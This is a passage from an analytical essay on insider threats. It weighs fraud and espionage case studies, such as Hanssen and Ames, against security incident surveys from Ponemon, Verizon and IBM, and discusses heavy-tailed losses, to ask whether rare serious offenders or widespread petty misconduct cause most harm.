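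Most offenders in the 2012 study also needed little skill. In 57 of the 80 cases they misused access they had been given, or got round a procedure by non-technical means, such as delivering altered bank statements to customers by hand. Only six cases involved someone in a technical job, and three of those people worked on a helpdesk. One of the few skilled offenders, a software developer at a credit card company, guessed a colleague's password and built a back door that credited him with 46 million reward points, which he turned into $300,000. That is well above the median, but many offenders without technical skills stole more.

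### How strong is the "low and slow" finding?

The first of the report's six findings is that criminals who took a "low and slow" approach did more damage and escaped detection for longer. The claim about detection is true by definition, because the researchers identified the slow frauds by how long they lasted.

The first half rests on a 25% difference, $479,000 against $382,750. Even if losses varied only moderately, with a lognormal σ of 1, chance would often produce a larger gap between two groups of about 23 cases, and the losses in this study vary more than that. The comparison also depends on whether the $28m fraud is included, since adding it to 23 shorter frauds would raise their average to about $1.5m, well above the average for the longer ones. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that the data show no definitive correlation between duration and loss.

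The dividing line is also odd, because the report uses 32 months both as the average time to detection and as the point dividing the shorter half of cases from the longer half. Elsewhere it gives median durations of 6 months for frauds involving personal data and 19 months for the rest, so a typical fraud was much shorter than 32 months.

The slow frauds do show that one person's small thefts can add up. Among frauds that lasted 32 months or more and had a known number of thefts, the average was 132 thefts, or 58 without one extreme case of 756. Those two averages imply that the researchers had counts for only nine or ten frauds. A fraud of $479,000 spread over 58 thefts averages roughly $8,000 per theft, below the $10,000 approval threshold that the report uses as an example.

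### Why one study finds so little collusion

In the 2012 study, 16% of cases (13 of 80) involved collusion, whereas 49% of those in ACFE's 2026 survey had more than one perpetrator. Part of the gap comes from which cases the 2012 figure counts. The 80 include 13 frauds by outsiders, which the chart on collusion leaves out, and 14 insider cases where the researchers did not know whether anyone else took part. Without these, the rate is 25% (13 of 53).

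The rest probably comes from differences in the kinds of crime. Nearly half of ACFE's cases involve corruption, and a bribe requires someone to pay it. The Secret Service cases are mainly computer-based frauds on financial firms, where a loan officer, for example, can change a record alone. The 2012 study also did not count subordinates as colluding if a manager tricked them into helping, as managers often did. ACFE's respondents report how many perpetrators they believe there were, while a prosecutor may charge only the person with the strongest evidence against them. Fraud size is a less likely explanation because the median losses in the two datasets are similar.

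The 2004 study suggests that collusion rates depend heavily on which cases researchers select and what they count. It covered the same industry as the 2012 study and used some of the same sources, yet in 74% of its incidents someone who took part or stood to benefit knew about the insider's plans or activities. That category is broader than collusion, but the figure still makes it hard to believe that bank insiders nearly always act alone. In nine of the 13 cases where the 2012 study did find collusion, the partner was an outsider.

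### What American spies were paid

Espionage does harm that isn't financial, such as the death of an informant or the loss of a code. Researchers also have unusually complete lists of espionage cases. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), written for the US defence research centre PERSEREC, covers 209 Americans. They include people who passed secrets, people who tried to, and some whom prosecutors allowed to plead guilty to lesser charges.

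Her tables don't score damage, so they can only suggest how concentrated it was. About a quarter of the offenders (54) were intercepted before they passed anything. Another 38 spied for less than a year, and 56 spied for five years or more. If the short careers averaged six months and those who spied for one to five years averaged three, these 56 account for at least 58% of the years of spying. A long career gives a spy more chances to do harm, but a single document can do more damage than ten years of reports.

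Payment is a rough guide to how much the buyer valued the information. Herbig's figures cover 172 people. The right-hand column below gives an estimated total for each group, based on the geometric midpoint of its payment band or, for the top group, the minimum of $1m each.

| Payment | Spies | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | $0 |
| Under $10,000 | 28 | under $0.1m |
| $10,000 to $99,999 | 32 | $1.0m |
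| $100,000 to $999,999 | 14 | $4.4m |
| $1m or more | 4 | at least $4m |

On this estimate, four spies (2% of the total) received at least 42% of the money, and 18 spies (10%) received nearly 90%. Foreign governments therefore seem to have found most of their American sources nearly worthless and a few extremely valuable.

But payment is a poor measure of the harm done by spies who worked for a cause. Ana Montes, the leading Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for about 17 years out of conviction and did serious damage to American intelligence. Ranked by payment, she would look no more harmful than a sailor arrested on his first visit to an embassy. Sentences are another possible measure, and courts imposed life imprisonment on 21 of the 205 people whose outcome Herbig gives. However, plea bargains distort this measure, because prosecutors accept lighter sentences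 in exchange for information about the damage.

### Trusted, trained or skilled

Herbig's data on security clearances support the view that access matters. About 62 of the 209 people had no clearance when they began, but roughly a third of these relied on an accomplice who had one, and another quarter passed only unclassified material. High rank was less important. John Walker, one of the four who earned at least $1m, was a Navy radioman who handled codes. His job gave him access to secrets that many admirals had no reason to see, and he sold them for nearly two decades.

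Many would-be spies were inept. More than half volunteered, most often by contacting a foreign embassy, although the press had widely reported that the FBI watched the likely ones. Randy Jeffries had no clearance when he took home a pile of classified papers in the 1980s. He gave the Soviets more than 40 pages as samples, then asked undercover FBI agents for $5,000 because nobody had paid him yet.

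Some of the spies who lasted longest did use careful methods, which a foreign intelligence service had taught them. In 1985 Montes and the friend who recruited her, Marta Velazquez, travelled to Cuba on false passports, where they learned to receive coded radio messages and practised for lie-detector tests. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, spied for Cuba with his wife, Gwendolyn, for about 30 years. He memorised documents or took notes at work, and she typed up the material and passed papers to Cuban agents by swapping shopping trolleys in a supermarket. Someone else can therefore teach the necessary skills to an insider with good access, but it is hard for a skilled outsider to get a job with that access.

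The UK's main public study of such cases is the Insider Data Collection Study, published in April 2013 by the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), which advised important organisations on security at the time. It covered more than 120 cases from government and business. About three-quarters of the insiders had started on their own initiative, and only 6% had joined the organisation intending to abuse their access. The most common acts were disclosing sensitive information (47%) and corrupting an internal process (42%), while sabotage was rare. The typical offender was a permanent employee who had joined without intending to abuse their access, which agrees with the American studies.

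The UK study counts cases but doesn't measure the harm each one caused. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* sorts most of its computer cases into five groups, including "illegal lookups and process corruption" and helping outsiders who want to break into a network. A clerk who looked up a neighbour's address would count as one case, as would an engineer who let a foreign state into a power company's systems.

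### Robert Hanssen

The FBI agent Robert Hanssen spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia, on and off, from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. The US Justice Department's Inspector General investigated how he had escaped detection and reported, in a summary published in August 2003, that he had handed over thousands of pages of secret documents and dozens of computer disks. These revealed American plans for nuclear war and the identities of dozens of human sources, at least three of whom the Soviets executed.

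The Inspector General concluded that Hanssen escaped detection because of long-standing weaknesses in the FBI's internal security, not because he was extraordinarily clever. Hanssen had put much of the Soviet money into a savings account in his own name and used an FBI telephone line to communicate with the KGB. In 1993 he approached a Russian military intelligence officer in person and said he was an FBI agent who had spied before. The Russians complained to the American government, but the FBI still failed to identify him. It never gave him a lie-detector test, and for years its investigators pursued an innocent CIA officer instead.

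He also had some skill. He worked in counterintelligence and knew how the FBI looked for spies. He hid his name from his Russian handlers, left packages at hidden sites instead of meeting them, and searched the FBI's case database for signs that anyone suspected him. On balance, his position explains more than his skill does, because the same precautions would have done little for someone without access to the names of American agents in Moscow.

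Even in this well-documented case, it is hard to say how much damage one man did, because Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer spying for the Soviets at the same time, had betrayed some of the same agents. If both men's damage assessments include the death of an agent they both betrayed, the total counts that death twice. If the assessments attribute the death only to the man who named the agent first, the other looks less harmful, although his information may have confirmed the first report and led to the death. Either way, the two men account for a large share of the known American losses of human sources in the 1980s. This is good evidence for the rare-offender hypothesis in espionage, though it leaves out any spies who were never caught.

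### Guarded sites and a damaged reactor

The political scientists Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan drew lessons for nuclear security from insider disasters in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They warn managers not to assume that serious insider threats exist only in other organisations, that background checks will find them, that colleagues will recognise warning signs, or that insiders never conspire. They add that staff often ignore security rules that get in the way of their work.

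The cases differ greatly in how much skill the insider needed. In 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards shot her dead. They needed almost no skill, because their jobs put them beside her with loaded guns that the Indian state had given them to protect her. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a later scientific review found the laboratory evidence less conclusive than the FBI had claimed. If the FBI was right, his crime required both expertise and access to anthrax.

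Bunn and Sagan chose these cases because security had failed. The cases are therefore a good guide to how controls fail, but they don't show how often guards attack the people they protect or how many warning signs are false alarms. A manager who acted on every sign that looks obvious after a disaster would investigate many harmless employees.

In August 2014 a saboteur opened a valve at the Doel 4 nuclear reactor in Belgium and drained about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from its turbine. The turbine overheated and the reactor stayed shut until December. Estimates put the cost at more than $100m. Investigators suspected someone with authorised access, but they have never publicly identified a culprit. Opening a valve takes far less technical ability than writing a logic bomb that deletes 10 billion files, yet the Doel sabotage cost more than 30 times as much because the saboteur could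 reach a more valuable machine.

### Do small offences grow into large ones?

If serious offenders usually start with petty offences, the two hypotheses partly merge, and an employer could prevent large losses by acting on small ones. Cummings and colleagues use diagrams in which arrows link causes to effects to describe how petty offences might lead to serious ones. A chain of causes that leads back to its starting point forms a loop, which can reinforce a change or counteract it.

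In one model of fraud by managers, the manager starts stealing to solve a personal problem, such as debt. The thefts continue after the problem is solved because the manager has come to depend on the extra income. Hiding the thefts creates more evidence, which the manager must also hide. Meanwhile, years of apparently loyal service lead colleagues to relax their checks, so they discover fewer problems and trust the manager even more. For non-managers, the model adds outside accomplices, who profit from the fraud and press the insider to continue.

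Another loop works against this growth. Managers who kept the monthly loss low attracted less attention, which gave them a reason not to steal larger amounts. The diagrams contain no numbers to show which effect is stronger. Cummings and colleagues describe the diagrams as hypotheses for later research, and built them from the same cases they are meant to explain. To test whether frauds escalate, researchers would need the sizes of successive thefts, which the report does not give.

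The models are organised around the fraud triangle, which attributes fraud to pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. The criminologist Donald Cressey developed it in the 1950s after interviewing imprisoned embezzlers, many of whom had money problems they felt unable to share with anyone. Cummings and colleagues mention the objection that the triangle fits ordinary employee theft better than management frauds of more than $1m. If the objection is correct, a model of gradual escalation may be least reliable for the frauds that cause most of the loss.

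Some cases do fit the pattern. A vice president at a credit union started by paying personal expenses with his corporate card. He then took cash advances, using fake invoices to justify them, and eventually signed a fake contract with his wife's organisation and paid it by wire transfer. A loan processor took out $39,000 in legitimate loans from her bank, then used her access to increase them several times and stole about $112,000 in total. Herbig describes Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor in Hawaii who began an affair with a Chinese student and then helped her with her research. He later took classified documents home and emailed her secrets.

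Ames escalated within about two months, so an employer would have had very little time to act on his first offence. In April 1985 he sold the Soviets a few names for $50,000. He later said he had intended it as a one-off trick to pay his debts, since he thought the men he named were already under Soviet control. In June he gave away more than ten of the CIA's and FBI's most important sources in the Soviet Union.

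Other offenders began with serious acts. Hanssen's first known betrayals, in 1979 and 1980, included naming Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet general who was one of the most valuable American sources of the Cold War. A temporary bank worker stole 12 bags of cash deposits, worth more than $92,000 in total, within three months. A branch manager at another bank met an identity thief through his father and, after refusing at first, sold him the details of 25 customers. Nothing in the account of the manager's case suggests earlier thefts. The logic bomb did nearly all its damage in a single attack.

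Other offenders stole for years without obvious escalation. An accountant added a fake employee to a client's payroll and took more than $100,000 over six years, an average of about $1,400 a month. She had paid back $23,000. If her thefts grew at all, they stayed small enough that nobody noticed until the client was preparing to buy a house.

In the 2012 study, insiders had worked for the organisation for an average of more than five years before the fraud began, which suggests that most of them were not habitual thieves who started on arrival. But investigators date a fraud from the first theft they can find, and a few banknotes taken in someone's second year would leave little trace. In the 2004 study, 27% of the insiders had been arrested before, though the researchers do not say how serious the suspected offences were.

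### The petty offenders who never escalated

All these files trace the earlier conduct of known offenders. They can help to estimate what share of serious offenders began with petty misconduct, but an employer who catches someone padding a taxi receipt needs to know what share of petty offenders go on to do something serious. The two shares can be very different.

Suppose that 300 of a firm's 1,000 employees take small things from work, close to the rate that Clark and Hollinger found, and that one of them later embezzles $1m. In the firm's case files, 100% of embezzlers will have begun with petty theft. But only one petty thief in 300 became an embezzler, and dismissing all 300 would remove nearly a third of the workforce. Even if petty theft had no connection with embezzlement, about 30% of embezzlers would have a history of it, because about 30% of all employees do.

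The studies exclude many of the people needed for a comparison. Cummings and colleagues left out quite a few tellers who stole from their cash drawers, because the study was about crimes that used information technology. They also note that victims often don't prosecute small thefts, because the cost is high and the sentences are light. Herbig's dataset includes people who tried to spy and failed, but not clearance holders who took secret documents home out of laziness and never showed them to anyone.

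Cummings and colleagues accept that researchers can confirm a warning sign only by comparing offenders with a control group. To test whether minor offences lead to serious fraud, researchers would have to follow everyone an employer caught in a minor offence, along with similar colleagues with no such record, for perhaps ten years. Serious fraud is so rare that the study would need many thousands of people. It would also have to allow for the fact that being caught might stop some petty offenders and teach others to hide their thefts better.

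## Security incident surveys: negligence, misuse and malice

Case files describe people caught doing wrong on purpose. They leave out accidents, such as a nurse emailing a patient list to the wrong address or an engineer leaving a database open to the internet, though either can cost an employer more than a theft. Surveys of security incidents count these accidents alongside theft and sabotage, and are the usual source for the claim that most insider loss comes from negligence.

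### Ponemon's figures

The Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, first estimated the cost of insider incidents in 2016. Its seventh study of these costs, *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations, which lost an average of $19.5m each in 2025. The table compares its results with those for 2019, from the institute's *Cost of Insider Threats* (2020).

| Type of incident | Incidents per organisation, 2019 | Cost of each, 2019 | Annual cost, 2019 | Incidents per organisation, 2025 | Cost of each, 2025 | Annual cost, 2025 |
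|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 14.5 | $307,111 | $4.6m | 13.8 | $747,107 | $10.3m |
| Malicious insider | 5.4 | $755,760 | $4.1m | 6.3 | $742,125 | $4.7m |
| Stolen credentials | 3.2 | $871,686 | $2.8m | 5.3 | $842,462 | $4.5m |

In 2025 the average malicious incident cost almost exactly as much as the average negligent one. Negligence cost organisations 2.2 times as much as malice over the year, almost entirely because they had 2.2 times as many negligent incidents.

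Six years earlier, organisations had 2.7 negligent incidents for every malicious one, but a malicious incident cost about 2.5 times as much, so the annual totals were close. Since then, the average cost of a negligent incident has risen by 143%, while that of a malicious incident has fallen slightly. If negligent incidents had still cost $307,111 each in 2025, they would have cost $4.2m per organisation, less than the malicious ones.

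The claim that negligence costs twice as much as malice therefore depends on why mistakes became so much more expensive. DTEX, the security company that sponsored the 2026 study, links the latest increase to "shadow AI", employees' use of unapproved AI tools. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* puts that increase at $1.5m per organisation in one year, from $8.8m to $10.3m. But most of the increase since 2019 came earlier, and changes in which organisations were surveyed could explain some of it.

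Stolen credentials are an odd category in a study of insiders, because the thief is an outsider who has obtained an employee's password, often by phishing. Without this category, negligence accounts for 69% of the annual cost and malicious insiders for 31%.

The published incident counts are also inconsistent. Dividing 7,490 incidents by 354 organisations gives about 21 per organisation, but the averages for the three types add up to 25.4, the figure in DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026). At the same average cost, 21 incidents would bring the annual total to about $16.2m instead of $19.5m. The two counts may use different definitions. The 2020 edition does not have this discrepancy.

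### What "cost" includes

Ponemon divides the cost of an incident into seven activities: monitoring, investigation, escalation, incident response, containment, analysis afterwards and remediation. Containment cost the most in 2025, at $247,587 per incident. Escalation, which mainly means informing managers and organising a response, cost the least, at $39,728. Most of the measured cost therefore comes from finding an incident, stopping it and repairing the damage.

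The 2020 edition also describes methods for estimating the cost of lost information, damaged equipment and lost customers. For example, it bases the cost of a lost customer on the "lifetime value" of an average one. But the costs of the seven activities add up to the entire average cost of an incident, with no separate line for the value of what an insider took. If a clerk steals $2m and the security team spends $100,000 investigating, it is hard to tell how much of the $2m would be included in the reported cost.

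This way of counting narrows the measured difference in cost between a mistake and a crime. A company may spend about the same on investigating a leaked customer list whether an employee sent it to a stranger by accident or to a competitor for money. The competitor's use of the list could cost the company far more, but the security team's costs don't include lost sales.

Technology, including licences and the amortised value of software and hardware used to respond to incidents, made up 30% of the measured cost of insider risk in 2025. An organisation that buys more monitoring software can therefore raise its measured cost even if its employees behave as before. Insider risk accounted for 19% of IT security budgets in 2025, up from 8.2% in 2023, while the measured cost rose by 20%.

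### Who took part and who paid

Ponemon recruited only organisations that had suffered at least one material insider incident, so the $19.5m average applies only to affected organisations. It interviewed 8,750 people in IT or IT security. They usually know about lost laptops and leaked databases, but an embezzlement might go straight to the finance department and the lawyers. Ponemon also defines an insider incident as one that diminishes an organisation's core data, networks or systems, which would exclude many kickback schemes.

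The 2020 edition lists its limitations. Its sampling methods were "not scientific", so readers cannot calculate margins of error. The researchers did not test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that took part, and they believed their sample leaned towards companies with mature security programmes. Such companies may detect more minor incidents and contain serious ones sooner. The list also gives the sample as 507 companies, apparently in error, since the rest of the document gives 204.

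Participants in that edition estimated direct costs by marking a point on a number line, not by supplying accounting records, and estimated indirect and opportunity costs separately. Ponemon collected costs for four consecutive weeks at each organisation and scaled them up to a year. But the average incident took 77 days to contain, so four weeks would normally cover only part of an incident. If the 2026 study used the same method, its costs are based on 354 four-week periods, or about 27 years in total.

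The 2026 average for small organisations is hard to believe. Those with fewer than 500 staff spent an average of $8.9m on insider incidents, or more than $17,800 per employee, while those with more than 75,000 staff spent $28.4m, or less than $380 per employee. If the smaller organisations earned $200,000 per employee, insider incidents would have cost them about 9% of revenue, nearly double the 5% that ACFE's respondents guess for occupational fraud. Perhaps only small organisations with unusually bad incidents agreed to take part, or respondents marked similar points on the number line regardless of their employer's size.

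DTEX, which sells software that monitors employees' behaviour, uses the study to promote this kind of product. On its download page for the Ponemon Institute's report, it claims that the return on insider-risk programmes is "now Proven". It bases this on the finding that organisations with such a programme avoided an average of seven incidents a year and saved $8.2m. That is about $1.2m per avoided incident, while the average incident in the study cost $766,000. DTEX's technology chief described the avoided incidents as major ones, which could explain the difference. But nobody can observe an avoided incident, and organisations with programmes may differ from those without in many other ways.

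Larry Ponemon, the institute's founder, wrote in *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) that organisations were not making progress in reducing the cost or frequency of insider threats. But DTEX, the sponsor, opened its press release with the claim that faster containment and mature programmes were reducing losses. Sponsorship does not make the data false, and Ponemon conducted the research independently, but DTEX sells monitoring software and benefits from a high estimate of losses, whoever causes them.

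### Why negligence is different from petty misconduct

The petty-misconduct hypothesis concerns only deliberate rule-breaking, so a large total for negligence does not help determine whether serious or petty offenders cause most of the deliberate harm.

Suppose a hospital loses $10m a year to misdirected emails and lost laptops, and $5m to one dishonest finance director. Negligence accounts for two-thirds of its insider losses, and would still do so if dozens of staff had stolen the $5m in small amounts instead. Better email software and encrypted laptops could reduce the losses from negligence, but they wouldn't stop the finance director or the petty thieves.

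Ponemon's category also covers more than honest error. It includes staff who forget to install updates and those who do not follow policies for protecting confidential information. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* separates negligence, such as ignoring warnings from the IT department, from mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button, but the $10.3m covers both.

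Some of this conduct looks like petty misconduct. One of Ponemon's warning signs is employees breaking security policies to simplify their work. An engineer who pastes source code into a public chatbot to save an hour, knowing that his employer forbids it, breaks a rule on purpose but means no harm. A colleague who does the same without ever having read the policy unknowingly breaks the same rule. Security software records the same upload in both cases, so a survey can distinguish them only if someone asks both people what they knew.

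The survey's relevance to the hypothesis depends partly on how much of the "negligence" was knowing rule-breaking. If 45% was, that rule-breaking would cost about $4.7m per organisation, as much as all the malicious incidents. The malicious category must also contain many petty offences, since the average organisation reported six malicious incidents in a year and all six are unlikely to have involved offenders as serious as Leeson or Hanssen. Ponemon's categories do not separate serious malicious incidents from petty ones, so the survey cannot settle the question even if every figure is correct.

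### Verizon's breach counts

The American telecoms company Verizon collects records of security incidents from nearly a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, in which an unauthorised party obtained data. Most of them date from the year ending 31 October 2025. The report sorts breaches into patterns, including "privilege misuse", which is the unapproved or malicious use of legitimate access, and "miscellaneous errors", which covers accidents.

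| Pattern | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| System intrusion | 36% | 53% | 61% |
| Social engineering | 22% | 17% | 17% |
| Basic web application attacks | 9% | 18% | 10% |
| Miscellaneous errors | 25% | 12% | 8% |
| Privilege misuse | 8% | 7% | 3% |

These figures are shares of breaches, so like the case counts in the UK insider study, they don't measure losses. Verizon notes that a malicious employee can occasionally do more damage than an outside attack, especially if the employee has privileged access, but every breach counts equally in the table. For the total cost of misuse to equal that of error in the 2026 data, the average misuse breach would have to cost about 2.7 times as much as the average error breach.

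The insider share can also fall without any change in what insiders do. If 100 breaches consist of 81 outside attacks, 12 errors and 7 cases of misuse, and only the outside attacks double, errors fall to 7% of the total and misuse to 4%, not far from the actual figures for 2026. Some of the growth in outside attacks comes from a change in Verizon's data collection. For the 2026 report, it expanded its bulk collection of cases from large extortion and espionage campaigns and from ransomware groups.

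But growth in outside attacks would reduce the shares of error and misuse by the same proportion. Between the 2025 and 2026 reports, the error share fell by a third and the misuse share by more than half. So misuse also became rarer relative to error, and rounding is too small to explain the difference. Insiders may really have misused their access less often, but a change in the reports' contributors could have the same effect.

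The overall insider share also depends on the mix of industries in the data. In the 2026 data, internal actors took part in 19% of the 1,438 healthcare breaches and 5% of the 2,713 manufacturing breaches, which implies about 270 and 140 internal cases respectively. If the next report contained more manufacturers, the overall share would fall even if employees behaved as before. Verizon warns that industries also differ in what regulators require them to report.

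Across all industries, internal actors appeared in 12% of breaches, down from 18% a year earlier. Many of these cases were mistakes or unapproved shortcuts that went wrong. Where Verizon knew the insider's role, 75% were ordinary users and 19% were system administrators. Administrators presumably make up much less than 19% of most workforces, which suggests that access increases the chance of causing a breach, by accident or on purpose.

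Verizon's better-known "human element" figure, 62% of breaches, instead covers breaches to which people contributed unintentionally, including those in which an outsider tricked an employee into opening a malicious link. Such an employee is closer to a victim than to an offender.

### IBM's cost per breach

Verizon's breach report doesn't include figures for losses, but IBM estimates the cost of a data breach each year. The Ponemon Institute also does the research for this series. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) studied 600 organisations that had breaches between March 2024 and February 2025. Breaches caused by malicious insiders were the most expensive, at an average of $4.92m, according to Security Boulevard's *IBM Report Sees Drop in Global Data Breach Costs Except in U.S* (2025). Supply-chain compromises were next at $4.91m, followed by phishing at $4.8m.

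Malicious-insider breaches had the highest average cost for the second year in a row, at $4.92m, but their lead over supply-chain compromises was only $10,000, far too small to be meaningful in a sample of this kind. Malicious-insider breaches cost about 11% more than the $4.44m average for all breaches. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the overall average at a record $4.99m, and its headline findings concern AI-driven attacks rather than insiders. The $4.92m is not comparable with that average because the two figures come from different years.

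The same institute's two series put the cost of a malicious insider incident at $4.92m (IBM) and $742,125 (DTEX). IBM's figure covers only breaches that exposed thousands of records, whereas the DTEX study counts anything that diminishes an organisation's data or systems. Carrier Management, an insurance publication, quotes the $4.92m in the same sentence as DTEX's $19.5m, but the $4.92m is the cost of one malicious breach, while the $19.5m is a year's cost of all insider incidents, more than half of which were negligent.

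IBM's costs also come largely from the response. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that detection, escalation and lost business made up 63% of the total in 2026. Lost business features more prominently in IBM's study than in the DTEX study, which is probably another reason IBM's average is higher.

### The largest losses

Academic studies of cyber losses suggest that the largest losses are often too large or too rare to appear in an average from a few hundred organisations, and an average that misses them is not useful. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, analysed 956 thefts and leaks of personal data between 2000 and 2008, mainly in the United States, measuring each by the number of people whose data were lost. Above about 70,000 people, the sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 0.7, give or take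 0.1, which implies an infinite mean.

At that exponent, a sample 100 times as large would typically have an average about seven times as high, because it would include much larger breaches. The largest breach in the dataset was an attack on TJX, an American retailer, that probably exposed the data of more than 90 million people.

Maillart and Sornette found the same distribution in companies, schools, government agencies and medical organisations. The largest losses grew faster than the number of employees, so an organisation with ten times as many employees could expect its worst breaches to be about 20 times as big. They also inferred that an attacker who has broken in can steal many records with little more effort than a few, so the size of the loss depends mainly on how much data the compromised system holds, much as an insider's damage depends on access.

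These results measure breaches by the number of people affected, which is only a rough guide to cost. Notifying 90 million customers costs less per person than notifying 900. If the cost of a breach grew with the square root of its size, a tail exponent of 0.7 for people affected would become 1.4 for cost, and the mean cost would be finite. Researchers also disagree about the shape of the tail. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest, 2016) fitted a lognormal distribution, whose mean is finite, to the sizes of American data breaches.

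Studies that use financial losses still find very heavy tails. The tail index of 0.6 to 0.7 that Chen and Wang list for cyber losses comes partly from *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (2019), in which Martin Eling and Jan Wirfs used a database of operational risks. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 recorded by Advisen, a commercial data provider. The mean loss exceeded the median for every type of event, and some tail estimates were below 0.5.

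Ponemon's costs vary much less between organisations than ACFE's fraud losses would suggest. In 2019 the mean annual cost was $11.45m, the median was $10.80m and the highest of the 204 organisations spent $26.99m, only 2.4 times the mean. If each organisation had 23 incidents a year, with costs as unequal as those in the lognormal fitted to ACFE's frauds, the mean would be about twice the median and the costliest organisation would typically spend around 15 times the mean. Response costs probably do vary less than stolen money. But the highest value was already nearly $26.5m in the earlier edition that Schick (2018) describes, and it barely changed while the mean rose by almost a third.

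IBM deliberately excludes the largest breaches. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that breaches in IBM's 2026 sample ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records. Under Maillart and Sornette's power law, about 70% of breaches above 70,000 records would exceed that range, and the TJX attack was nearly 800 times its upper limit. IBM's average may be a reasonable guide to a moderately large breach, but it cannot show whether malicious insiders cause the worst ones.

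Leaving out large losses could affect the comparison between malice and negligence. Malicious incidents in the DTEX study would have matched the annual cost of negligence if they had averaged $1.64m each instead of $742,125. A survey that misses the largest losses can easily understate the average by that factor of 2.2. The gap is about $2bn a year across the 354 organisations, equal to three losses the size of the $691m currency fraud in the 2004 banking study. Losses that large are far rarer than three a year, so most of the missing money would have to come from more ordinary frauds.

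The largest mistakes are missing as well. In the Advisen data, average losses from errors in configuring or installing IT systems were among the highest of any event type. One of the biggest breaches in Maillart and Sornette's data affected more than 25 million people whose details were held by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. An analyst had taken the data home to work on, and in 2006 a burglar stole the equipment that held it. The analyst was an insider with unusually broad access, but he meant no harm.

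In the Basel exercise, banks recorded actual losses rather than staff estimates, and processing failures also cost far more than internal fraud. Negligence may well be the larger expense for many organisations, even if Ponemon's dollar figures are unreliable. But this comparison doesn't show whether dishonest staff do most of their damage through one large fraud or many small ones.

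## Undetected cases and why the sources disagree

The evidence so far comes in five kinds, and each has its own rules about what to count.

| Evidence | What counts as a case | Who reports it | Lower threshold | What counts as loss | Hypothesis the design favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator surveys | A whole fraud, however many thefts it contains | Fraud examiners | No fixed sum, but only each examiner's largest case | Money taken, or the size of a false entry in the accounts | Rare offenders |
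| Bank loss records | A loss event of any cause | The bank | €20,000 in the main Basel comparison | What the event cost the bank, including fines | Rare offenders, though a short record can miss them |
| Self-reports, stock counts and experiments | An admitted act, a missing item or a false claim | Employees, shops and researchers | None | Often nothing, otherwise the value of stock or a few dollars of overpayment | Petty misconduct |
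| Case files | A known offender or incident | Investigators and courts | Serious enough to pursue | Money stolen, or harm that nobody has priced | Rare offenders |
| Security incident surveys | Harm to data or systems, including by accident | IT and security staff | Varies by survey | Mainly the cost of the response | Neither, because negligence dominates |

Researchers can disagree about the same company even if none of them makes a mistake, because their methods capture different cases. Suppose that in one year a retailer's staff commit 1,000 thefts of $200 each and its finance director embezzles $2m. Five employees also email customer files to the wrong people, and each mistake costs $100,000 to fix. The embezzlement is 91% of the deliberate loss. A fraud examiner who must describe the largest case reports only the finance director, and the court files probably contain nobody else. A loss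 log with a €20,000 threshold includes the embezzlement and the five emails but none of the thefts. An anonymous questionnaire finds many thieves and at most one embezzler. A security survey counts the five emails as negligent incidents and may omit the embezzlement, because it did no harm to data.

How a source measures loss matters as much as which cases it includes. Cheating experiments let participants steal a few dollars at most, and security surveys count mainly the cost of responding to incidents, so neither can record the full size of a large theft.

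The sources therefore disagree much less than they seem to. A third of employees can steal something each year while a few frauds account for most of the stolen money. But except for stock counts and some experiments, these methods record only offences that someone noticed or admitted, and the offences they miss could change the balance between petty and serious ones.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

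Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated how much fraud normally goes undetected by studying companies that suddenly came under suspicion (*How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, 2023). Arthur Andersen audited roughly a fifth of large listed American companies, including the energy company Enron. Andersen collapsed after Enron's accounting scandal broke in late 2001, and its clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to look for old frauds, as did journalists and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

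The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750m. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Since it had already begun, the new scrutiny could not have deterred it. They then calculated

detection rate = (share of other companies caught) ÷ (share of former Andersen clients caught)

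This formula holds only if Andersen's clients were as likely as other companies to commit fraud before the collapse, and if the extra scrutiny afterwards exposed all the fraud they had committed.

| Misconduct | Estimated detection rate | Companies committing it in an average year and eventually caught | Estimated share committing it, caught or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 29% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
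| Misstated accounts, excluding clerical errors | 34% | 13.5% | 41% |
| All securities fraud alleged in class actions | 47% | 3.4% | 10% |
| Cases in the Securities and Exchange Commission's enforcement releases | 52% | 2.6% | 8% |

The last column uses a single detection rate of 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%), which Dyck and colleagues calculated by pooling the first two kinds of misconduct, the ones new auditors were best placed to find. Their main estimate is that 10% of large companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Using securities fraud's own detection rate of 47% would lower this to 7%. They consider 47% too high because a new auditor would be unlikely to discover, for example, that a company had hidden a price-fixing deal from its shareholders.

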